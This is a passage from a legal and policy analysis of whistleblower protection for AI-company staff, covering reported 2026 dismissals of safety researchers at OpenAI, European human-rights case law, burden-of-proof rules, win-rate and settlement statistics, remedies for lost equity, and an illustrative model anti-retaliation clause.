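| NDA in any US state | Public policy doctrine | Hard to predict |
| NDA or trade secret claim in the EU | Whistleblower Directive, Articles 21 and 24 | Anything not needed to reveal a breach of EU law |
| Trade secret claim in the EU, including some lawful wrongdoing | Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5 | Disclosure for private ends |
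| Contract between a UK worker and her employer | Section 43J | Anything that is not a protected disclosure, including most public criticism |
| Ban on copying documents | Whistleblower Directive, Article 21(3); no clear US or UK rule | Hacking; in the US, indiscriminate copying |
| Classified information | None of these rules | Disclosure outside authorised channels |
| Legal privilege | None of these rules, in general | Disclosing the lawyer's advice, though not the underlying facts |

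## Is an employee protected for telling an outside safety group, the press or the public?

An employee who tells an outside safety group, the press or the public is usually not protected in the United States, where whistleblower laws mostly cover reports to public authorities and to people inside the company. European law sometimes protects an employee who gives confidential documents to a journalist. The question became urgent in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information.

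### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

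OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was or who received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a second Journal report from later that month, which gave more details. In September a news article had described Astra, a new OpenAI model, as using a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging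 app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. The table combines the letter with what each of them posted on X.

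| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and never shared company intellectual property |
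| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

The letter also recommends that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. To protect that discussion, the researchers want clear rules on how staff may work with those groups.

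OpenAI said the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

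On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that the letter has 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply. OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly, and there is no sign that the researchers have sued.

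### What is still in dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited its rules on information as the reason. Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The accounts of the phone checks and the Signal chats come from press reports, and OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation.

The main dispute is whether any confidential information left the company. The researchers say none did. But their letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials "before sharing them", so he did share something with outsiders. The disagreement may be about whether what remained was confidential. An honest employee and an honest security team could disagree about that, especially if the rules were unclear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says the company was developing them "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

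The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them simply for privacy, as well as to leak secrets. They also remove evidence that could have cleared the researchers. OpenAI may not need to prove a leak, because its policy treats using unauthorised communication channels as misconduct.

The two sides also disagree about motive. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The suspicion is understandable, since Altman had promised outside evaluators wider access less than three weeks earlier. But OpenAI also had reasons to worry about security. According to Free Press Journal, police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging an OpenAI meeting room.

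OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Would whistleblower law protect the three researchers?

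Article 33 would not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because private organisations are not competent authorities. Also, nothing published suggests that the conversations were about corruption.

California law would probably not protect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, commented on the case before the researchers had given their side. In the post that Nolan quotes, he explained that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He wrote that he would withhold judgment on the dismissals until more facts were known.

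Korbak's official role does not solve this problem, because an evaluator the company invited is neither a public agency nor a colleague.

The letter's complaint that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" is a serious criticism of how the company treats its staff, but unclear rules alone would not make the researchers' dismissals illegal. A California employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, including a bad one.

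The researchers would have a better case if OpenAI dismissed them for something they said inside the company. Balesni says he discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. If he warned a person with authority over him about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 might protect that warning. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, California law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI would then have to reveal much more about its investigation than it has so far. But the open letter does not identify a particular internal report that led to the dismissals.

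Illinois may become an exception to the American pattern, because its new clause on disclosing violations of the state's AI law lists no recipients. An employee could argue that the clause protects her for telling a safety group, or even a newspaper, that her company skipped a required audit. But a court might protect only disclosures to the recipients listed elsewhere in the act.

An American employee who wants outside advice is safer starting with a lawyer, because the federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer. The lawyer could then ask a technical expert general questions without revealing the secret. This is slower than messaging a friend at METR, and the immunity probably does not apply if the danger breaks no law.

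### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned the public about the dangers of AI. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his resignation and that his warnings drew lawmakers' attention. It describes them as warnings about the direction of the technology and does not mention any disclosure of Anthropic's confidential information.

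An NDA does not stop a former employee from giving his opinions, and Anthropic had already promised not to enforce its old non-disparagement terms. Someone in this position needs little help from whistleblower law, because the company can no longer dismiss him.

He still gave up his job to speak freely. If he had stayed and given the same warnings to newspapers, California's whistleblower laws would not have stopped Anthropic from dismissing him. His warnings are also harder to check than a test record. Readers can judge his expertise and reasoning, but if his fears rest on internal results, he cannot show readers those results.

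### The European Court of Human Rights

European law offers more protection for disclosures to the press. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including the UK and every EU member state. The US Constitution also protects free speech, but only against the government, so it does not help an employee fired by a private company.

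In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights set out six criteria for deciding when Article 10 protects a whistleblower. Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General. He gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were pressuring prosecutors over a case against police officers accused of mistreating detainees. The Prosecutor General's Office dismissed him, and the Court ruled unanimously that the dismissal violated his right to freedom of expression.

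The Court applied the same criteria to a private company's employee in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist sixteen confidential documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns, that showed legal ways of paying little tax. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of offences that included theft and breach of professional secrecy. The Grand Chamber, the European Court's highest formation, ruled in his favour by 12 votes to 5.

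| Criterion | *Guja* | *Halet* |
|---|---|---|
| Could the person have used another channel? | No. There was no reporting procedure, and the Prosecutor General had known of the problem for months | No. The tax arrangements were legal and were PwC's normal business, so only the media could be effective |
| How strong is the public interest? | Very strong, because the letters concerned political pressure on prosecutors | Strong, because the documents added to a European debate on tax avoidance |
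| Is the information authentic? | Yes | Yes |
| How much harm did the disclosure do? | It damaged confidence in the prosecutors, but the public interest outweighed this | It harmed PwC, its clients and professional secrecy, but the public interest outweighed this |
| Did the person act in good faith? | Yes, with no sign of a grudge or wish for gain | Yes, for the same reasons |
| How severe was the penalty? | Dismissal, the heaviest available | A criminal conviction and a €1,000 fine, after he had already lost his job |

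The confidentiality of the documents counted against Halet but did not decide the case. The Luxembourg appeal court had considered the harm to PwC and found that the documents contained little that was new. The European Court thought this approach too narrow. It held that a disclosure can contribute to a debate that has already begun, and that judges must weigh all the harm, including harm to PwC's clients, against all the public benefit.

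*Halet* matters to AI staff because the whistleblower in that case exposed legal conduct. The Court recognised three kinds of disclosure: unlawful conduct, conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and matters that cause legitimate public controversy. The public interest in disclosure is usually strongest for unlawful conduct and weakest for merely controversial matters. An engineer who exposes a reckless but lawful release would argue that the release was reprehensible.

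The Court's reasoning about channels could help her too. If releasing models with weak safeguards is her company's normal practice and her managers have approved it, an internal report may achieve nothing. But she would still have to explain why she did not go to a regulator. That would be easier in a country without an AI regulator than in an EU country, where the AI Office accepts reports.

Harm could be the hardest criterion for her. A tax return embarrasses the company that filed it, but a test record showing how to attack a power grid could help someone do it. The Court would probably be more sympathetic if she gave the journalist the result but not the method. It would also expect her to check her facts. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor reported a colleague for suspected euthanasia after reading only the electronic patient files. The paper files would have shown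 that his suspicion was unfounded, and the Court found that his dismissal did not violate Article 10. An engineer who relied on one surprising test without looking at the follow-up tests could have the same difficulty.

Neither *Guja* nor *Halet* involved a private safety group. Telling one evaluator in confidence does less harm than telling a newspaper, so the criteria should be easier to meet. But the public also learns less, and the employee would have to show why that evaluator could do something useful with the information.

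The test is hard to use in advance because an employee has to predict how judges will weigh six criteria. She must also normally take her case through the national courts first. Guja won five years after his dismissal, and Halet won more than ten years after he gave the journalist the documents.

UK legislation gives a London employee somewhat clearer conditions. Under section 43G of the Employment Rights Act, she can go outside the company and the official list of regulators if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions:

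- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to it or to a regulator on the list.
- No listed regulator covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.
- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a listed regulator.

A tribunal considers whom the employee told when deciding whether she acted reasonably, so it might be more likely to accept a careful report to an expert evaluator than a post on social media. Section 43H relaxes the further conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify, but she would still have to persuade a tribunal that her choice of recipient was reasonable.

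### Should the law protect disclosure outside government?

The best argument for protecting disclosure to outside experts is that they may understand a warning better than officials do. A prosecutor who receives a record of an AI model's reasoning may not know whether it shows a dangerous plan or a harmless mistake. METR's staff study such records for a living. They could also prevent a mistaken report by telling an engineer that she has misread a result before she alarms a regulator.

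Outsiders have also exposed problems that companies did not volunteer. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept quiet about at least one other incident until external investigators found it.

Turner, Scorah and Koch see the dismissals as evidence against letting companies police themselves. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", which leaves each company free to decide what an evaluator learns. If the company can also dismiss an employee for telling the evaluator more, the evaluator may learn only what the company wants it to. This is a good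 reason to protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions during an agreed investigation, but a weaker reason to protect someone who sends secrets to any outside group she trusts.

Bullock's view is more persuasive for that second case. A private group may have no secure place to keep a dangerous file and no legal duty to keep it secret. Its staff can leave for a competitor and take what they know. Almost anyone can start an organisation and call it a safety group, including someone who wants AI secrets for a rival or a foreign government.

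A public authority can also get expert advice without the law having to protect disclosures to every safety group. It can receive the report in confidence and hire METR or another evaluator to examine it under a duty of secrecy, so the employee keeps her legal protection and the expert sees the evidence. This works only if the authority recognises that it needs help and has the power to act. It is doubtful whether a California authority has that power when a danger breaks no law.

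Hiring experts does not solve a lack of will. In their October letter, the House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Employees in that position need someone else to tell. If the government also ignores them, perhaps because it wants its own country's companies to stay ahead, publicity may be the only way to put pressure on the company or the government.

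In October 2026, in the week of the dismissals, California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission began an investigation into its safety practices, according to Nolan. An employee with evidence about those matters could have taken it to officials who were already investigating. She would therefore have had a weaker case for going to the press first than someone whose report had gone unread for months.

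The EU's Whistleblower Directive and UK law protect employees who go public mainly as a last resort, with exceptions for urgent or very serious cases. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for something similar. Such a rule gives companies a reason to build reporting channels that work, because an employee whose warning gets a proper answer has less right to go public.

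## How well do protections of this kind work?

In the countries and industries with published figures, employees lose most retaliation complaints that reach a formal decision, though a fair number of other complaints settle before then. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI companies, so any estimate of how well the law protects their staff has to rely on data from other fields.

### What the treaty's reviews found

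Von Soehnen reported in April 2018 that about 70% of the states reviewed in the first cycle of peer reviews had received a recommendation on Article 33. Reviewers asked some states to consider passing or amending a law, others to bring scattered rules together, and others to consider enforcing their existing rules more effectively. Von Soehnen cites Androulakis and Betti's 2017 study of the first-cycle reviews, written for UNODC.

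Article 33 only requires states to consider protection, so a recommendation does not mean that a state broke the treaty. A state's law may also fail in practice even if reviewers made no recommendation. Von Soehnen found that the bodies receiving reports often did not count them, and that many countries had hardly any court rulings on whistleblower protection. Without such records, it is hard for reviewers to judge more than the text of a law.

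The 70% figure is also old, and UNODC does not seem to have published a newer one. Every EU country has passed a whistleblower law since then, so the share of states with an obvious gap is probably smaller now. The reviews are also slow. According to the Global Civil Society Coalition for the UNCAC's *Meaningful transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2026), the longest review in almost all regional groups took around eight years, and a country can rewrite its law in that time.

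Two civil society groups, the UNCAC Coalition and the Government Accountability Project (an American group that represents whistleblowers), used an open questionnaire for their June 2025 survey on Resolution 10/8. Lawyers and campaign groups in 31 countries answered questions about legal protection, enforcement bodies, reporting channels and support services. Only a minority of the countries had comprehensive laws, and few had a protection body with enough money and authority. According to the published summary, which gives no counts for these findings, nobody independently verified the answers.

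A larger version followed in November 2025, with 57 respondents in 48 countries, and this time the UNCAC Coalition gave numbers:

- 21 countries had a dedicated, comprehensive whistleblower law, and another 17 relied on provisions in other laws.
- 13 had passed new laws or reforms since 2023.
- About 18 made the employer prove that a report was not the reason for its action.
- Four had explicit safeguards against lawsuits meant to silence people.
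- Three dealt with the misuse of NDAs.

The figure for NDAs, which would be alarming for AI staff if it were accurate, is probably too low. Respondents came from countries including Bulgaria, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires all four to stop contracts from overriding a whistleblower's rights. With 57 respondents for 48 countries, a single person or group must often have described a whole legal system. The organisers also campaign for stronger laws. Their counts are a rough guide to which protections are rare, but they do not measure how many whistleblowers kept their jobs.

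### Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal?

A retaliation lawsuit depends on why the company acted against the employee, and the company holds most of the evidence. When that evidence is unclear, the burden of proof decides who loses.

Suppose that the engineer reports the false filing to California's Attorney General in April. In June the company cuts three of the ten people on her team, including her, and explains that she did badly in a performance review in May. She can show that she did well in January, that the manager who wrote the May review knew about her report, and that he had complained about it in an email. A California court would take the case in two steps:

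1. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. It does not have to be the main one.
2. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose the judge accepts that the report contributed to her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her without it. If the law made her prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, she would lose. In California she wins, because the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard means roughly "highly probable", and 60% is not enough. The company would have a much better defence if a manager who had never heard of her report had put her on the redundancy list in March.

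| Law | What the employee must show | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Her report contributed to the dismissal | It would have dismissed her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The same | The same |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), if Congress passes it | The same | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | She made a report and then suffered harm | It had justified grounds for its action, to the standard that national courts apply |

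The EU Directive makes the first step easier for employees. Once an engineer in Paris proves that she made a report and was dismissed, the court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, so she does not have to find an email linking the two. At the second step, the employer faces a higher standard of proof under American law, which requires clear and convincing evidence, than under the Directive. UK law is harder on dismissed employees than either, because the report has to be the main reason for the dismissal.

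In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that whistleblowers suing under Sarbanes-Oxley do not have to prove that their employer acted with "retaliatory intent". Trevor Murray, who wrote research for investors in commercial mortgage bonds, told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury found in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove such intent. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision.

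This matters for AI staff because a manager can punish someone without ill will. He might like a safety tester and still replace her because her reports keep delaying releases. Under *Murray*, an employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim has to prove only that a protected report contributed to the manager's decision, not that he was hostile. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same rules of proof, so the ruling would probably apply to it too.

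A year later, Murray's case against UBS, which had dismissed him in 2012, was still unresolved. In February 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial, this time because the judge had described a contributing factor too loosely.

### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. Landymore, summarising a Wall Street Journal report for the website Futurism, writes that she had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* adds that the company told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague.

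She calls the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI denies that her objections played any part.

The order of events fits both accounts. OpenAI may have dismissed her over a complaint that was true, or one that was false but that its managers believed. It may have used the complaint as an excuse. Its reasons may also have been mixed, if it would normally have given an executive a warning but dismissed her because she had become inconvenient. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other staff draw their own conclusions from this.

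A court would want to know when the colleague complained, whether the investigators knew about the employee's objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against others. The company would have most of the relevant records. An employee can usually get them only by suing, so she has to decide whether to sue before seeing them.

Even a favourable burden of proof helps only someone who made a protected disclosure. In California, an objection to a lawful product often does not count as one, and the court would then never consider why the employer acted. The same obstacle applies to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who disagree with the company about why it dismissed them.

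### How often do employees win?

*Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021), written for the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, is the broadest study of results. It looked for published retaliation rulings in 37 countries that had passed national whistleblower laws before 2018. For most countries the search ran from the start of the law until 2019, but for the UK and the US it covered only one year because there were so many cases.

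Whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases that courts or tribunals decided on the merits, or 21%. The results varied a good deal:

- In England, Scotland and Wales, whistleblowers won 31 of 224 cases, or about 14%.
- Among US federal employees, 7 of 65 won on the merits.
- Among US private-sector employees, 5 of 16 won on the merits. The figure falls to 5 of 29 if it includes cases that failed on procedure.
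- In Serbia, whistleblowers won 80% of 15 cases.

Of the 37 countries, 22 had no published rulings, so the overall figure depends on a few countries, above all Britain.

The 21% figure does not measure a whistleblower's chance of getting any help. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves a higher proportion of weak cases for the courts. But the figure also leaves out people who never sued, perhaps because they could not afford a lawyer.

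A well-written whistleblower law does not guarantee good results. Feinstein and colleagues scored each country's law against 20 best practices. American law scored 16, among the highest, yet few American whistleblowers won. Norway's law scored 1, but the only Norwegian case in the study succeeded, and the country's general employment law is strong. Canada's law also scored 1, and the official who controlled access to the tribunal had almost always refused it. Only two cases reached the tribunal, and the whistleblowers lost both.

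US Labor Department figures give a better view of settlements. An employee who wants to bring a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim must first complain to the department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. The table totals OSHA's results for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It includes three safety laws because their subject is closer to AI danger than securities fraud is.

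| Law | Complaints decided or closed | OSHA found for the employee | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to federal court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 | 156 | 466 | 89 | 83 |
| Railway safety | 1,318 | 20 | 168 | 895 | 122 | 113 |
| Food safety | 376 | 2 | 73 | 233 | 7 | 61 |
| Aviation safety | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 0 | 60 |

OSHA found in favor of only about 1% of the Sarbanes-Oxley complainants, but another 19% settled. Under the three safety laws, between 14% and 20% of complainants either won a finding in their favor or settled. The figures do not show how much the companies paid, so a settlement could be anything from several years' salary to a neutral reference. Employees whose complaints OSHA dismisses can still ask for a hearing before a judge.

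None of these figures is specific to AI companies. Staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta could have filed some of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, but the tables do not break the results down by industry or by what the employee had reported. The figures also predate most of the events that prompted AI whistleblower laws. The latest year on OSHA's statistics page, as archived in May 2026, was fiscal 2023.

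Delay can do as much damage as a bad decision. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint. Three more years passed before his deposition began, and he took his own life before it was finished. Sarbanes-Oxley lets an employee go to federal court if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same. The aviation law does not allow this, which is why nobody in the table went to federal court that way.

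OSHA may have become slower at handling whistleblower complaints. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while the number of complaints rose, according to Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed law, employees of AI companies would file their complaints with the Department of Labor, which OSHA is part of.

Win rates also don't measure whether anyone fixed the problem. Most whistleblowers report because they want someone to investigate, as von Soehnen points out, and protection means little to them if nobody does. There is some evidence that reporting helps. Feinstein and colleagues cite research by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who found that companies with more internal reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both encouraging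 reports and obeying the law.

### What does an employee get if she wins?

Whistleblowers who win their cases often recover less than they lost. Feinstein and colleagues write that many "lose by winning", because awards are small, cases are expensive and decisions take years. AI staff face a further difficulty because employment law mostly measures loss in wages, and much of their pay is in equity.

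Suppose the engineer has a salary of $250,000 and a grant of shares worth $1.2 million, which vests in equal parts over four years. The company dismisses her after one year, when $900,000 of the shares have not vested. Six months later she finds a job with the same salary but no shares, and two years after the dismissal she wins her case.

She has lost $125,000 in salary. If the law doubles back pay, she gets $250,000. But if she had stayed, another $600,000 of shares would have vested by then. If the court treats those shares as pay and doubles them too, she gets $1.45 million. American courts can count lost equity as part of an employee's loss, but the outcome depends on the statute, the terms of the share plan and proof of what the shares were worth, which is hard to find when a company is not listed. She would get the value of the last $300,000 of shares only if she got her job back and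 they vested, or if the court compensated her for them separately.

| Remedy | Where an AI employee might get it | Value to someone with unvested equity |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank, section 1102.5, S. 1792 if passed | High if vesting resumes, but few people want to return after years of litigation |
| Back pay | Single under Sarbanes-Oxley; double under Dodd-Frank and S. 1792 | Low unless the court counts shares as pay |
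| Damages | Most of these laws, and full compensation under the EU Directive | High if she can prove what the shares were worth |
| Interim relief | SB 53, the EU Directive, UK law | High if it keeps her employed while shares vest |
| Financial reward | SEC programme | Possibly very high, but only for securities violations |

Interim relief, a temporary order while the case continues, may be the most valuable remedy for someone with unvested equity. A judge can prevent the loss of that equity by ordering the company to keep the employee on its payroll, so nobody has to value the shares years later. In the UK, an employee must apply within seven days of her dismissal, which is very little time for someone who has just lost her job and may not have a lawyer. She must also convince a tribunal that she is likely to win. If the employer refuses to take her back, the tribunal can order her pay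 and other benefits to continue until the hearing, and those benefits arguably include vesting.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA can order a company to reinstate an employee while it appeals, but only after finding in her favour. OSHA made only nine such findings in six years, so hardly anyone can count on being reinstated this way. Interim relief is also rare elsewhere, according to the UNCAC Coalition's November 2025 survey. Government Accountability Project and Transparency International's *Recommendations on the protection of people who report corruption* (2023) urged the treaty's parties to provide interim relief, along with compensation for the indirect and future consequences of retaliation.

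Rewards depend on what the government recovers, not on what the employee lost. In successful cases with penalties over $1 million, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog* reports that the award fund held nearly $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. An employee would need to help the SEC collect at least $6.7 million to replace $2 million in equity, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI.

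A reward can therefore make up for a lost career, even if the employee never proves retaliation. But if releasing a dangerous model breaks no law, there is no penalty from which to pay a reward. Rewards also make it easier to question a whistleblower's motives. At a June 2025 event described in the UNCAC Coalition's *Civil Society Perspectives on Strengthening Whistleblower Protection through Resolution 10/8 Implementation* (2025), a speaker from an African support group said that people there often dismiss whistleblowers as disloyal or motivated by money.

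### What AI employees expect

A whistleblower law cannot encourage people to report if they have not heard of it or do not trust it. UNODC's Corruption & Economic Crime Branch notes that countries still identify reluctance to report as one of the main challenges in implementing the convention, even though more of them now have such laws.

There is very little evidence on AI staff in particular. In the anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, AI employees either did not know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective response to an urgent problem, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

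Wilson and colleagues give quotations but no sample size, response rate or percentages. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and the most frightened people may not have answered.

It is plausible that employees who report concerns will face subtle consequences, and the remedies deal with these poorly. A company can leave an engineer out of meetings, move her to a dull project or give her a smaller share grant the next year. Most of the laws discussed here forbid such treatment if it is serious enough, but each act is hard to prove and may bring too little compensation to justify a lawsuit, even though it can harm her career.

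The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 predicted that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Nobody has published a survey that could test this by comparing attitudes before and after the dismissals.

There are no public data on how many AI employees have reported a danger, suffered for it, or won a case. The first official figures may come from California, where SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, starting in 2027. The summary will be anonymous and will count reports, so it may show whether employees use the law but not whether the law protected them.

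## What would an Article 33 for AI companies have to say?

An Article 33 for AI companies would have to ban retaliation outright, cover dangers that break no law, and override confidentiality agreements. Article 33 does none of these things. The clause below is an illustration, not the text of any bill. It is written as a national law so that an employee could enforce it in court.

> **Illustrative model clause**
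>
> 1. Nobody may retaliate against a protected person for a report under this clause.
> 2. A protected person is anyone, paid or unpaid, who learns of a problem through work on an AI system or through non-public access granted by its developer. Former workers, job applicants, helpers, close relatives and people wrongly suspected of reporting have the same protection.
> 3. A report may concern a breach of any law in developing, testing or using AI. It may also concern a substantial and specific danger from an AI system to life, public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law or the developer has not released the system. A court must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its gravity.
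> 4. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and shows such a breach or danger. Motive is irrelevant.
> 5. The person may report, in any order, to the AI Reporting Office, to another public authority responsible for the matter, or to someone at the developer or the person's own employer who has authority to deal with it. If the Office misses a deadline in paragraph 8, the person may make the danger public.
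> 6. Retaliation is any harm or threat of harm. It includes dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of equity or of the chance to sell it, loss of access to a system, and interference with immigration status.
> 7. No company may make, keep or enforce an agreement that prevents, discourages or sets conditions on a report. A person who discloses a secret in confidence to a public authority or a lawyer is not liable if the report reasonably requires the disclosure. Model weights and instructions for causing mass harm may go only to the Office, and classified information only through authorised channels.
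> 8. The Office must acknowledge a report within 7 days and explain within 3 months what it has done. If the person reasonably believes that serious harm is imminent, the Office must do both within 3 days.

Many of these choices come from proposals for American law, including LawAI's design paper and Ganz and Koch's guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Sayidali and colleagues find three gaps in the bills before Congress: the bills do nothing about NDAs until someone has spoken, leave out unpaid testers, and do not clearly protect equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) offers draft amendments to the main bill, S. 1792, that would fill these gaps. Ganz and Koch co-wrote both of these works as well as the guide, so agreement among the three is not independent support.

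### Who has the duty, and who is protected?

A treaty that copied Article 33's "shall consider" would give an employee nothing to enforce. It could say "shall prohibit" instead, but she would still have to wait for her country's legislature to act.

A ban on retaliation also needs a penalty that a large company would notice. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California can fine a company up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, but only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that would be up to $50 million.

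They also want prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate, of up to five years if the report concerned a substantial and specific danger. This would deter managers personally, whereas a company can treat a fine as a business cost. But it might make them afraid to discipline anyone who had ever made a report. A fine linked to revenue seems the better first step.

The model clause protects people who had legitimate access to the information they disclose. Article 33's "any person" is too broad for a clause that also excuses people for disclosing trade secrets, because it would include someone who broke into a company's computers. A law that covers only employees is too narrow.

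Who the law covers matters most for outside testers. S. 1792, a U.S. Senate bill, covers contractors but defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers whose organisation tests a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer. If one of them discovered that the developer had reported only its best results, the bill would not protect her from retaliation by that developer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

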